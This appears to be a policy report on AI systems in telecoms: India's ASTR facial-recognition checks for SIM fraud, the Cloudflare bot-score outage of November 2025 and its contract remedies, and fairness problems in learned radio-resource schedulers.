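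Group size is a better safeguard. If the threshold is strict, nobody has 499 lookalikes by chance, while a photograph reused 500 times gives almost identical vectors. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition helps Indian authorities identify SIM fraudsters* notes that fraudsters also submit headshots taken from different angles. To catch those, the department would have to accept looser matches, which would also bring in more strangers. It would be more useful for judging the risk to honest subscribers to know how loose a match the department accepts, and whether a group of two is enough for a flag, than to know the total number of disconnections.

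Most people whom ASTR wrongly matches can still keep their numbers by completing re-verification. The 1,340 wrong matches in the example therefore show how many errors the later checks would have to catch, not how many numbers would be wrongly disconnected.

### Errors that may differ by group

The Hindu mentions studies of face recognition systems in India that found different error rates for Indian men and women. It lists poor light, ageing, facial expression and partly hidden faces as common causes of mistakes, and attributes some errors to training data that underrepresents certain groups. The studies covered systems other than ASTR, so they are a reason to test ASTR for bias but do not show that it is biased.

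The department claims "High Precision and High recall" for ASTR, but neither its description of the system nor the ministers' statements to Parliament include figures for either measure, or a breakdown by sex, age, region or skin tone. The department's remarks about turbans and burqas suggest that its engineers considered who might be harder to recognise, so they probably have at least some test results.

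A single threshold for everyone can treat groups unequally. If the software gives women's faces vectors that are closer together than men's, more pairs of different women will cross the threshold. At twice the false-match rate, the search in the example would return 2,680 wrong matches instead of 1,340. Women would then have to prove who they are more often.

At the next step, the operator may make the opposite error and fail to recognise an honest subscriber because her face has aged since the original photograph or she wore a head covering in it. If ASTR has already wrongly matched her with a stranger, this second error cuts her off. A poor photograph makes both errors more likely.

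### Photographs of people at the nine-number limit

In 2024 the department was also dealing with a separate problem: people who held too many numbers under their own names. Rediff reports that the department had found 1.6 million subscribers with 19.2 million numbers, an average of 12 each, and that operators had disconnected 6.6 million of the numbers to bring these subscribers within the limit. By March 2025 the total disconnected for this reason had reached 11.9 million, according to the Rajya Sabha's records. But someone with nine numbers from one operator could still buy a tenth from another.

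The Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026), a circular dated 17 August, is meant to close this gap. From 23 August, the department was to use its Digital Intelligence Platform, an online system for exchanging data about suspected fraud, to share a photograph of every subscriber who had reached the limit. Operators download the photographs daily, and from 24 August they had to check new customers' faces against them.

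At first, operators could do the comparison the day after a sale. If they found that a new number took someone over the limit, they had to suspend it immediately until the matter was resolved. By 30 November, they had to build the check into the sale, so that the shop would refuse such a customer before the number went live. As of early December, there appears to be no public report on whether they met that deadline.

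The new check is easier than ASTR's full search because it covers fewer faces. If the shared collection held 1.6 million photographs, roughly the number of people over the limit in 2024, a false-match rate of one in a million would still give each new customer 1.6 wrong matches on average. At one in a billion, about one customer in 600 would have a wrong match. An operator could clear most of these people by comparing names as well, but that would also clear anyone buying under a false name.

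The circular requires operators to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" but lets each choose its method. Two operators may therefore set different thresholds, and one may accept a customer the other rejects. A determined buyer could also use the delay between when an operator activates a number and when the department groups it with the person's other numbers. In the department's example, the operator activates the number on 1 July and the department finishes grouping it on 5 July.

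A mistake here does less harm than one in ASTR's search for forged identities, because the person loses a new number but keeps any old ones. Still, a first-time buyer might be told that she already has nine numbers and leave the shop without a phone. She could look up the numbers in her name on Sanchar Saathi, the government's portal for subscribers. But the circular's workflow diagram appears to show only "clean groups" going to that portal, while officials and operators also see the groups with too many numbers or with changes of name. If so, the people with the most reason to check their group may be unable to see it.

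Disputes go to the department's regional offices, which the circular makes competent to decide "all issues" arising from it.

The department had planned a larger system, due in December 2026, that would store facial vectors and check each buyer across all operators in real time, according to ThePrint. Hindustan Times' *Government scraps plan for shared biometric database of telecom users* (2026) reported on 22 August that the government had dropped its plan for a shared database, presumably this one. The circular, issued five days earlier, relies on the existing platform and covers only people at the limit. It still gives every operator photographs of people who may never have been that operator's customers.

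### A fraud score for banks

The same platform carries a second kind of flag, the Financial Fraud Risk Indicator. Launched in May 2025, it sorts suspicious phone numbers into medium, high and very high risk of financial fraud. The department assigns the level by analysing data from police, banks, operators and others. It then shares the result with banks, other lenders and payment services, which decide what to do. When a payment involves a flagged number, a bank might warn the customer, delay the payment or refuse it.

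This is more flexible than disconnection, because a bank can respond to a doubtful score with a warning and let the customer go ahead, much as a call labelled as spam still rings. But when the bank refuses a payment, it relies on a score that the department calculated, so a customer who complains to the bank may reach someone who can't explain or correct it.

Financial institutions reported that the indicator had prevented more than ₹14 billion in potential fraud by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. In October the minister put the figure at over ₹50 billion in 15 months, IANS reports, and said that Indians had lost more than ₹228 billion to such fraud in 2024. The minister's figure, converted to a yearly rate, would be about 18% of that loss. The savings would be large even if the true figure were half as big.

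The amount of fraud prevented may well be smaller than the reported total, which counts payments that banks refused or that customers abandoned after an alert. Some of those payments may have been legitimate, and some fraudsters will have tried again with another number or another bank. A count of refused payments that later proved legitimate would help separate these cases, but neither official statement includes one.

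A flag can also affect a person's accounts outside the phone network. The platform circulates a list of disconnected numbers with the date and reason for each. One of ASTR's aims, according to ITU's *AI & Facial Recognition Powered Solution for Telecom SIM Subscriber Verification*, a project entry at the UN's telecoms agency, is to share flagged numbers with banks, payment wallets and social media platforms. By March 2025 WhatsApp had removed 1.7 million accounts linked to numbers on such lists, according to the Rajya Sabha's records. Someone whom ASTR misidentifies could lose a phone number, then a messaging account, and find payments harder to make. Neither the 2021 procedure nor the August circular includes a step for telling banks and platforms that a flag was wrong.

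### Secrecy, and getting a number back

The case for ASTR is strong where the same photograph has been reused hundreds of times. The frauds are also serious. ThePrint cites losses of ₹19 billion in 2024 from "digital arrest" scams alone, in which callers pose as police on video and frighten people into handing over their savings. There is no official figure for how much fraud ASTR itself has prevented, since the savings that ministers quote are attributed to the risk indicator.

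The department has disclosed little that would let outsiders weigh this benefit against the errors. MediaNama requested the ASTR contract under India's right to information law, but the department refused in 2023, citing confidentiality. The Hindu reports that MediaNama's request also did not reveal how the department protects the photographs or how long it keeps them, and that subscribers received no public notice of this use. The retention period matters more as the department finds other uses for ASTR. It has also used the system to search for criminal suspects and missing people, and to help identify about 165 of the dead after the Balasore train crash in June 2023.

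As with spam filters, there is good reason to keep the matching threshold secret, but knowing how many honest people were flagged would not help a fraudster. The department does not have to wait for India's proposals for reporting AI failures before publishing that number, because the 2021 instructions already require operators to send its regional offices monthly counts of successful and failed re-verifications, transfers, surrenders and disconnections. For the reasons above, those counts would not give a perfect error rate, but they would show how many people passed the check. They would be much more useful with the number of people who never responded.

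The best remedy for a person with a flagged number is to pass re-verification before the deadline. New user identification rules, notified in August 2026, may remove that chance in some cases. According to *Telecommunications User Identification Rules 2026 Explained*, a summary by the consultancy Corpseed, the government can order the immediate suspension of a number issued in breach of the rules, then require a fresh biometric check, and order disconnection if the person doesn't complete it. Gandhi's *DoT notifies amended rules for telecom cybersecurity* describes a further power, from October 2025, to suspend numbers without prior notice to the user.

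The slower procedure seems to remain in force alongside these powers. The Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions to be specified on the portal* (2026) requires operators to follow the government's instructions when they re-verify someone, and a list on the department's portal, *Circulars/Notifications/Presentations/Others*, files the 2021 instructions under the new rules. A subscriber may therefore get 60 days or no warning, depending on which power the government uses. ThePrint reports that Delhi Police told a government committee that fraud typically happens within hours of a SIM card's activation, which is a real reason to act quickly. That reason is much weaker for a number that someone has used for ten years.

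Under the new rules, complaints about biometric checks after a suspension go to the operator's grievance procedure. Operators must also offer another biometric method to people who cannot use face capture because of an injury or impairment. An operator can correct its own records and repeat a comparison, but it did not run the search that produced the flag and may be unable to say which other face led to it.

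The regional office that can decide the dispute is part of the department whose software raised the suspicion. Neither the 2021 instructions nor the August circular sets a time limit for the office's decision or provides compensation for the weeks without a phone.

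## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

On 18 November 2025, a bad data file for a single AI model shut people out of websites around the world for about three hours, whereas a wrong spam label or fraud flag harms one subscriber at a time. Bloomberg's *Widespread Cloudflare Outage Blocks NJ Transit, ChatGPT Websites* (2025) listed ChatGPT, the social network X and the transport agency NJ Transit among the unreachable sites. All three relied on Cloudflare, an American company that carries and filters traffic for websites.

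### How Cloudflare scores a request

When someone opens a page on a Cloudflare customer's site, the request goes first to a Cloudflare server, usually one nearby. The server sends back a stored copy of the page if it has one, and otherwise fetches the page from the site's own machines. It also screens out attacks. Cloudflare said in its *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that more than 20% of the web sat behind its network and that it had about 332,000 paying customers.

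Part of the screening deals with bots, programs that send requests automatically. Some bots are welcome, such as those search engines use, but others try stolen passwords or copy whole sites. According to Cloudflare's *Bot scores*, a machine-learning model examines features of each request, such as the technical details a browser sends, and estimates the probability that a human sent it. Cloudflare converts this probability to a score from 1 to 99. A score of 1 means the request is almost certainly automated, 2 to 29 means it probably is, and 30 or more means it probably came from a person. A score of 0 means Cloudflare did not evaluate the request.

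The website's owner decides what to do with the score. A shop might block every request that scores below 30, or ask the visitor to pass a test first. Because Cloudflare supplies the score and the shop sets the threshold, a wrongly blocked visitor cannot tell which company made the mistake.

### How a permission change stopped the traffic

Bots change their tactics often, so every five minutes Cloudflare rebuilt the file that lists the model's features and sent it to every machine in its network. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, a detailed account published the same day, Cloudflare's chief executive traces the failure to a change in database permissions (Prince, 2025).

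The program that builds the feature file runs a query to get the column names of one table. The query did not specify which database to look in, but this had never mattered because the program had access to only one. The new permissions also gave it access to the underlying tables, which hold the same columns, so the query now returned features more than once.

The file then went to the proxy, the software that handles each request. To save time, the proxy reserved memory in advance for at most 200 features. The model used only about 60, but the bad file exceeded the limit. (Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but twice 60 is only 120, so the file either more than doubled or already listed features that the model did not use.) The proxy's code detected that the file was too long and returned an error, but the next instruction was written on the assumption that no error could occur.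 The program crashed, and visitors saw an error page.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear on customers' websites |
| 11:32 | Engineers start investigating, a minute after an automated test detects the problem |
| 11:48 | Cloudflare acknowledges the problem publicly |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two internal services around the failing proxy |
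| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files and successfully test an old one |
| 14:30 | The old file reaches the whole network and most services recover |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The errors came and went, which misled the engineers. Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually across a group of database machines. The query produced a bad file if it ran on a machine that already had them, and a good file otherwise. Each file replaced the previous one across the network, so a website could fail, recover and fail again. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by the internet monitoring company ThousandEyes, describes tests that could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. Once all the database machines had the new permissions, every file was bad and the errors became constant.

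Internal errors rarely fix themselves and then return, so the engineers suspected an attack. They also knew of a recent series of attacks that had flooded websites with traffic. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down by coincidence, which led some of the team to think that someone was attacking both systems. The engineers took 129 minutes from the first errors to become confident about the cause, and another 53 to get a good file to the whole network.

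### A visible failure and a silent one

Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. The bad file caused the new proxy to return errors. The old one kept running but could not compute bot scores, so it gave all traffic a score of 0. Sites on the old proxy that did not use the scores were unaffected. A shop with the rule described above would have blocked every visitor, because 0 is below 30. A rule that blocked only scores of exactly 1 would have let every bot through.

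The new proxy's failure was easy to see because the error page pointed to Cloudflare and outside companies could measure the errors. Some site owners responded by sending visitors directly to their own servers, and ThousandEyes saw a growing number of sites do this from 11:48. This restored access but made connections slower, especially over long distances. For X, the network delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds, while the delay from Seattle only doubled, to about 8. These sites also lost Cloudflare's filtering, and experts warned that this may have exposed them to attacks that Cloudflare normally stops (Krebs on Security, 2025). Many other sites could not switch. Most customers could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page used a Cloudflare bot test that had also failed.

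The old proxy's failure was much harder to notice. Sites refuse some requests every day, so a refusal does not suggest that anything has broken. Prince's graph of the outage shows server errors, which would not include requests blocked by a site's own rules. He acknowledges that sites with such rules would have seen "large numbers of false positives" but gives no figure. CAKE, a Cloudflare customer that summarised the incident for its users, mentions only an intermittent effect on bot scores during the recovery.

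Many people may have been wrongly blocked. On 5 December, a different fault affected only sites on the old proxy, and Cloudflare (2025) reported that the affected sites accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. The old proxy therefore carried at least that share in December, and probably in November too, though only some of its sites would have blocked visitors by bot score.

The old proxy probably did less harm overall, since most sites without such rules could keep working, so at 13:05 the engineers moved the two internal services onto it. But an owner whose site was blocking real customers had to find out from its traffic logs or a drop in sales. The blocked customers had no more information than the clinic whose calls carry a spam label.

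### Was this an AI failure?

The fault was in the software around the model, not in how the model assessed its inputs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Cloudflare's technology chief, Dane Knecht, blamed a "latent bug" in a service behind the bot filter.

The model did make the outage bigger, however. A bot detector goes out of date quickly, so Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes, or 288 a day, far more than staff could review by hand. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), which combines a repair plan from December 2025 with a progress report from May 2026, describes how the company released new software much more carefully than configuration changes. New software went first to employees' traffic and then to growing numbers of customers, and it could be withdrawn automatically if something went wrong. Configuration changes, including the feature file, skipped these stages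 and reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds.

The December outage involved no machine-learning model, which is a good reason not to put too much of the blame on AI. Engineers were protecting customers against a newly discovered security flaw and wanted to turn off an internal testing tool that got in the way. They sent the change to the whole network at once. It triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years, and the affected sites were down for about 25 minutes. Both outages happened because Cloudflare sent a change everywhere before trying it on a small part of the network. AI adds to this risk because models like the bot detector need many urgent updates.

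### What Cloudflare changed

In November Prince promised that Cloudflare would check files from its own systems as strictly as files from users, add more emergency switches for turning features off, and review how each part of the proxy fails. The company had not finished this work when the December outage began. Engineers triggered that outage by using an emergency switch on a type of rule they had never switched off before, which showed that one of the promised remedies carried its own risk.

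By May 2026, Cloudflare said it had completed the work that would have prevented both outages. Most configuration changes now go out in stages, and a system called Snapstone monitors for errors and reverses any change that causes them. New coding rules ban the instruction that crashed the proxy, except in tests and one type of setup file. AI reviewers check all code against these rules and flag possible violations for an additional human review.

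If a bad feature file still gets through, a Cloudflare machine that cannot read it now keeps using the last good version. If the machine has no good version, the bot filter fails open, letting traffic pass without the bot check, rather than failing closed and refusing the traffic.

For bot scores, the best fallback is the last good list of features, since a list from five minutes ago is nearly as useful as a new one. Failing open lets in some bots, but most sites would prefer that to losing all their visitors. Login systems need to fail closed instead. Cloudflare Access, a service that controls who can enter a company's internal systems, did this during the outage. People who had already logged in could keep working, while most others got an error page. This was inconvenient, but nobody whose login failed reached the internal systems.

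A system can also fail open in one place and closed in the next. The old proxy passed requests on with a score of 0, and customers' own rules then blocked them. Letting traffic through helps only if those rules treat a missing score as unknown. In December 2025, Cloudflare addressed part of this problem by proposing that the proxy let traffic through with a "passable classification" if the bot filter failed. It also said that some services would probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed. A site under constant attack might reasonably prefer to fail closed.

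Cloudflare says that its systems would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible, because even a short trial on a few machines would have revealed that the file crashed the proxy, but the evidence comes only from Cloudflare. Its April 2026 drill, which involved more than 200 staff, tested emergency access to its tools, not the response to a bad feature file.

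Releasing changes in stages also affects who bears the risk. In the system that runs customers' own programs, Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first. A fault should then harm far fewer people, but those people have no contractual right to compensation.

### What Cloudflare owed its customers

Cloudflare (2025) promises customers on its Enterprise plan that its service will work 100% of the time. When it does not, they can claim a credit against their fees, but they must report the problem within five business days and then submit evidence, such as the addresses of the affected pages and the length of the outage. Cloudflare's *Business Service Level Agreement* makes a similar promise to smaller companies on the Business plan. Cheaper plans include no such promise.

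Yuskeselieva (2026), in *When the Cloud goes down*, a technology lawyer's analysis of the outage, sets out the formula for Enterprise customers:

credit = multiplier × minutes of outage × share of visitors affected × monthly fee ÷ minutes in the month

The multiplier is 10 with standard support and 25 with premium support. The Business formula has no multiplier. The table applies these formulas to November's 43,200 minutes, on the assumption that the outage affected every visitor. The Enterprise fee is Yuskeselieva's example of $25,000 a month, and the Business fee of $250 is invented.

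| Length of outage | Business | Enterprise, standard | Enterprise, premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 minutes | $0.75 | $752 | $1,881 |
| 182 minutes | $1.05 | $1,053 | $2,633 |
| 360 minutes | $2.08 | $2,083 | $5,208 |

The three lengths come from different accounts of the same outage. Cloudflare's December plan puts it at about two hours and ten minutes, Prince's timeline gives 182 minutes from the first errors to the main recovery, and Yuskeselieva assumes six hours. Even with this longest estimate, the resulting credit of about $5,200 is less than 1% of the $600,000 loss she assumes for a company that earns its money online.

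The company could not recover the rest through the contract. Cloudflare's *Enterprise Subscription Agreement* (2025) makes credits the only remedy for missed service levels and, as far as the law allows, excludes claims for lost sales or profit. It also limits Cloudflare's total liability to 12 months of fees, with a few exceptions. Credits are capped at six months' fees a year, or one month's on the Business plan. Many smaller customers have agreed to settle disputes by arbitration and not to join class actions, according to a copy of the self-serve contract on ConductAtlas.

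A shop on the old proxy would have had a harder time claiming even a credit. The Enterprise contract makes customers solely responsible for the rules they write, including any outages those rules cause, so Cloudflare could argue that the shop's own rule had blocked its visitors. The shop could reply that its rule had worked until Cloudflare supplied a false score. That seems the better argument, but the shop would first have to notice the problem and report it within five business days.

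These terms kept the outage's cost to Cloudflare low. In its annual report filed in February 2026, under *Commitments and Contingencies*, the company said that credits and refunds had not caused any material costs to date. Management also did not expect any pending or threatened legal case to do serious financial damage. Customers did not leave in large numbers at first. Cloudflare added a record of nearly 37,000 paying customers in the quarter that included both outages, although annual contracts may have delayed some departures.

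Visitors to the affected websites had no claim under these contracts. The Enterprise agreement refers to them as "End Users" but gives third parties no rights except those it expressly grants. A traveller who could not buy a ticket online might complain to the transport company, and any refund or compensation would depend on that company's own terms. A claim against Cloudflare would have to rest on general law, such as negligence or product liability. Cloudflare's agreement would not require the transport company to share with her any credit it received for the outage.

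## Sharing radio capacity: which users a learned controller serves worse

Software that learns to share out radio capacity can favour some users without anyone noticing, because an unfair split, unlike the Cloudflare outage, produces no error page.

### How a base station divides time and frequency

A base station divides its radio band into narrow strips of frequency and its time into slots of a millisecond or less. One strip during one slot is a resource block, and an ordinary scheduler gives each block to a single phone. The 5G test network in *Practical RIS Gain without the Pain* (2026) splits 40 MHz into 106 strips and starts a new slot every half millisecond, so it has about 212,000 blocks to assign each second, counting transmissions both to and from phones.

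Phones report how well they receive the signal. A block carries fewer bits for a phone at the edge of the cell than for one near the mast, because the data needs more protection against errors. The scheduler has to choose between giving a block to the phone that can fit the most data into it and giving it to the phone that has had the least data so far.

Suppose a near phone would get 20 Mbit/s if it had every block, and a far phone would get 2 Mbit/s. There are three common objectives:

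- Maximum total throughput gives every block to the near phone, since each block carries ten times as much data there.
- Proportional fairness maximises the product of the two speeds. If the near phone gets a share *t* of the time, the product is 20*t* × 2(1 − *t*), which is largest when *t* is one half.
- Equal throughput requires 20*t* = 2(1 − *t*), so *t* is 1/11. The far phone gets 91% of the time.

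Jain's fairness index, (Σx)²/(nΣx²), measures how even the speeds *x* of *n* users are. It is 1 when all speeds are equal and 1/*n* when one user gets everything. For the proportional split it is (10 + 1)² ÷ (2 × (100 + 1)), or 0.60.

| Objective | Near phone | Far phone | Total | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum total throughput | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Proportional fairness | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.60 |
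| Equal throughput | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 1.00 |

The proportional split gives both phones the same amount of time, but it scores only a little better than cutting the far phone off because the index here compares speeds. The index would be 1 if it compared time instead. The score also depends on the averaging period. If a phone gets nothing for ten seconds and double its share for the next ten, its average over the twenty seconds is fair, but a video call would be ruined.

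A scheduler can reach any of these splits with one formula. Comșa, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, give each block to the phone with the highest value of

(speed the phone could get now)^β ÷ (its average speed so far)^α

With β at 1, an α of 0 gives maximum throughput and an α of 1 gives proportional fairness. At α = 10, which the paper calls maximum fairness, the two phones in the example would get about 2.2 and 1.8 Mbit/s.

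### How a controller learns from a reward

Engineers fix α and β in a conventional scheduler. A reinforcement-learning controller tries different allocations, usually in a simulator, and receives a number after each one. Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Cooperative MARL for Joint Downlink PRB and Power Allocation*, trained one for a simulated city street with a rooftop base station and receivers on moving vehicles. In each slot the controller reads every receiver's signal quality, recent speed and record of successful transmissions. It then decides what share of the blocks each receiver gets, and a fixed program picks the particular blocks. A second learned program divides the transmitting power. The simulator works out how much data arrived and returns a reward:

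reward = (1 − *w*) × total throughput + *w* × Jain's index

Total throughput is scaled to between 0 and 1, and the weight *w* sets how much fairness counts. Training makes the controller more likely to repeat choices that earned high rewards. These rewards are its only guidance about whom to serve.

A reward that includes a fairness term can still be highest when one user gets nothing. In the two-phone example, let *w* be 0.5 and divide the total by 20, the most the cell can carry. Cutting off the far phone then scores 0.75, equal speeds score 0.59, and the proportional split scores 0.57. Equal speeds score highest only when *w* exceeds about 0.62, and the proportional split never does. Adding up the logarithms of the speeds instead prevents a cut-off from scoring highest, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

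Jain's index protects individual users even less as the number of users grows. In a cell with 100 phones, cutting one off while the other 99 share capacity equally lowers the index only from 1 to 0.99.

Whoever sets *w* therefore decides how poor the far phone's service can get. That person may be an engineer at the vendor, and an operator that buys a closed product may not know the value.

### What happened to the worst-served users

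On the simulated street, the learned controller carried 5.58% more data than proportional fairness with equal power, and Jain's fairness index fell slightly. A slight fall can still mean a real loss for one user. If three vehicles received 10 Mbit/s and a fourth received 7, the index would still be 0.98. Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues also give a 10th-percentile figure, but it measures the cell's total throughput when that total is low, not the throughput of the slowest vehicle.

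A controller can also treat users unequally when nothing distinguishes them. Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, simulated a small cell, mainly with three users, whose signals varied at random in the same way. They rewarded a deep Q-network, a standard learning method, for total throughput minus a penalty for power use, and it came to favour some users over others. Its score on Jain's fairness index was 0.738, against 0.910 for a simple rule that gave everyone the same power.

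Over a long period, equal power would give identical users equal speeds and an index close to 1. The 0.910 figure suggests that the index compares speeds moment by moment, so some of the gap may even out over time. But the extra inequality brought no gain in average throughput, which was statistically indistinguishable from that of the simple rule. The controller's results also varied far more between training runs than those of a simpler learning method. When users are identical, which one gets worse service is an accident of training, so an auditor who compared rural with urban users, or old phones with new, could miss the inequality. Learning methods better suited to the problem carried more data, so these results are evidence against this method, not against learned control in general.

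*SCAR* comes closer to a guaranteed minimum. Comșa and colleagues trained controllers to adjust α and β so that the spread of users' speeds stayed within limits derived from a criterion of the Next Generation Mobile Networks alliance (NGMN), an industry body. The criterion limits how many users may fall far below the average speed. The controller receives full reward inside the limits. It usually loses reward for moves that make service less fair than the limits allow, or fairer than they require at the expense of throughput. In a test with 60 simulated users, no fixed setting consistently stayed within the limits. Condensing the signal reports before the controller received them raised the share of time within the limits from 56% to 88% on average across ten learning algorithms, and the best algorithm reached 98%.

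This is a good result for typical users. However, the check that determines the reward covers only users between the 30th and 70th percentiles of speed, so a controller could score well while the slowest 30% fell further behind.

### Bias without personal data

None of these controllers has data on a user's income, age or ethnicity. They can still disadvantage a group if its members tend to have weaker signals, use older phones or connect to less busy masts. Experiments support only one of the likely causes, a reward based on totals or averages.

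*Quantum Deep Learning for Massive MIMO User Scheduling* (2025) notes that maximising the total rate may leave users with poor channels without any service. A similar problem arose in a Wi-Fi experiment in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-based Coordinated Spatial Reuse for Next Generation WLANs* (2025), where several access points learned to coordinate their transmissions. Under a shared reward, every access point was rewarded even when the weakest failed to transmit, so they learned to maximise throughput even though the reward included a fairness element. Adding an individual reward for each access point kept the weakest one's throughput from falling too low, but reduced total throughput somewhat.

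A controller may also raise average satisfaction by disconnecting a user, and the average can hide this. *Selecting Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Network Control* (2026) uses a simulator in which the reward is users' average satisfaction. Each base station gives all its connected phones the same speed, and unconnected phones do not count in the split. Dropping the far phone in the example would raise the near phone's speed from 1.8 to 20 Mbit/s. Whether this raises average satisfaction depends on how steeply the satisfaction score falls for the phone left out.

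Three other causes are plausible, but there appears to be no published measurement of any of them in a live network:

- **Sparse rural data.** A controller trained mostly on busy city cells has seen few examples of long distances and scattered users, and may handle them badly.
- **Older handsets.** A phone with fewer antennas gets less data from each block, so a controller that seeks throughput would treat it like a phone further away. People with less money tend to keep phones longer.
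- **Energy saving.** Software that switches off quiet cells will tend to pick places and hours with few users. If 2% of users each lost 80% of their speed, the average would fall by only 1.6%, which a modest saving in power could outweigh.

Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, list geography and device type among the factors that could skew a future network's allocation. *Toward hyper-adaptive AI-enabled 6G networks for energy efficiency* (2025) warns that energy saving should not come at the expense of under-served users. Neither warning is based on measured effects. Energy saving could also reinforce itself if people with poor service used their phones less, making their cell look even quieter.

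### Physics, cost and the contract

An operator can reply that unequal speeds are nobody's fault. Under proportional fairness, the far phone in the example gets a tenth of the near phone's speed because the scheduler gives both phones the same time, and the far phone's signal carries a tenth as much data in that time. Making the speeds equal would take 8.2 Mbit/s from one person to give 0.8 Mbit/s to the other. A mast that serves fifty people also costs more per person than one that serves five thousand. And someone who bought a cheap plan with a speed cap can't fairly complain that a neighbour who paid for more gets a faster connection.

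Differences in plan and signal are good reasons for many differences in speed, so any test for bias should compare people on the same plan with similar signals. But they cannot explain a difference in speed that appears when only the scheduler changes.

*FairShare* (Hashemi Natanzi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for satellite internet. Its schedulers follow fixed rules rather than learning, which makes the cause of any gap easier to see. The simulation had 1,000 users around New York and enough spectrum to serve about a third of them at any moment. Picking users at random served 35% of both urban and rural users, while picking those with the strongest signals served 39.3% of urban users and 25.7% of rural ones. The satellites and users were the same in both cases, so the gap came from the rule, but its size depends on the simulation's assumption that satellites aim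 their beams at cities.

Every scheduler in that study scored above 0.95 on Jain's fairness index. The index cannot exceed the share of users who get any service, so if it counted every user at a single moment, it could be at most about 0.35. The published figure must therefore exclude unserved users or average over many rounds. Either way, it doesn't show which users went unserved.

The proposed remedy reserves part of the spectrum for each type of area, then picks the users with the strongest signals within each part. Reserving 35% for rural users, who make up 30% of all users, reversed the gap, and the scheduler served 41% of rural users and 28% of urban users. The average signal quality of those served barely fell. In a simpler test, a 25% rural share slightly favoured urban users and a 30% share favoured rural users, so the share that serves both groups equally lies between the two.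 A regulator can read and check a quota more easily than a trained controller, but someone has to justify the number chosen.

An operator could test a learned controller the same way, by replaying identical signal conditions under proportional fairness and listing how much each user gains or loses with the controller. Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues already compare their schedulers under matched conditions.

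### India's standard for rating fairness

In 2023, India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the Department of Telecommunications, published a fairness standard, TEC 57050:2023, OpenGov Asia reports. The earlier consultation aimed at a voluntary assessment, according to Digital Policy Alert. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom work at TEC, describe three steps: a questionnaire rates the risk of bias, the assessor chooses measures and thresholds, and tests then compare outcomes between groups.

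*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), a software tool that implements the standard, gives the formulas. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups in the chance of a good outcome, and disparate impact is the ratio of the two chances. Both suit yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a user gets service. For the satellite figures, the difference is 39.3% − 25.7%, or 13.6 percentage points, and the ratio is 1.53.

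Speeds fit less well because the assessor has to choose what speed counts as good. With a threshold of 1 Mbit/s, both phones pass under proportional fairness, but at 2 Mbit/s the far phone fails. Under equal throughput both phones fail at 2 Mbit/s, yet the parity difference is zero, which is the best possible score.

Other measures in the standard need a correct answer for each case. Equal opportunity difference, for example, compares how often people in each group who should get a good outcome actually get one. A spam filter has correct answers because each call either is or is not spam, but a resource block has no correct recipient. An assessor could count everyone who requested data as deserving service, but the measures that use false positives would then depend on how often the network served people who had requested nothing.

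The standard combines its measures into a Bias Index for each attribute, such as location, and a Fairness Score for the whole system:

Bias Index = √(average of the squared gaps between each measure and its reference value)

Fairness Score = 1 − √(average of the squared Bias Indexes)

The two satellite measures are 0.136 and 0.53 (the ratio minus 1) when equal treatment is the reference. Together they give a Bias Index of 0.39 for location and a Fairness Score of 0.61. If the assessor also tests handset age and finds no bias, the score rises to 0.73, even though rural users are no better off. An operator should therefore publish the index for each attribute alongside the overall score.

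The choice of reference model can also make the index misleading. Prakash and colleagues measure the gaps from a baseline model trained to be fair, but in their test on American criminal-justice data, that baseline had a parity difference of 0.187, compared with 0.106 for the model they call racially biased. Unless those figures describe different attributes, the index gives better scores to models that resemble the one with the larger disparity.

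The standard focuses on supervised learning from tables of labelled data, which suits a spam filter better than a radio controller. Agarwal and colleagues propose additions for images, text and language models, but the standard would still not cover reinforcement learning. For radio, it would be more informative to measure each group's slowest speeds and the share of time its members spend below a usable minimum.

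### What European and American law requires

The EU's 2015 open-internet regulation protects traffic more directly than it protects people or places. Internet providers must treat all traffic equally, whatever its sender, receiver, content, application or device. They may manage traffic if their measures are transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate, reflect objective technical needs rather than commercial ones, and last no longer than necessary. Beyond that, they may block or slow particular traffic only to comply with the law, protect the network or deal with exceptional or temporary congestion.

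A scheduler is allowed to put video calls ahead of file downloads, and operators are allowed to sell plans with different speeds. Equal treatment does not guarantee equal results, so a subscriber at the edge of a cell would have a weak complaint about slower service. It would be harder to defend a controller that gave one brand of phone less capacity than another with the same signal. Contracts must explain how traffic management could affect the service, which may be difficult when the policy exists only as a trained model. Mobile contracts must state estimated maximum and advertised speeds, but need not state a minimum. *Ascertaining Trustworthiness of AI Systems in Telecommunications*, an Ericsson paper by Sen, Vasudevan and colleagues, goes further and argues that when an autonomous network allocates resources to particular regions, the criteria should be open.

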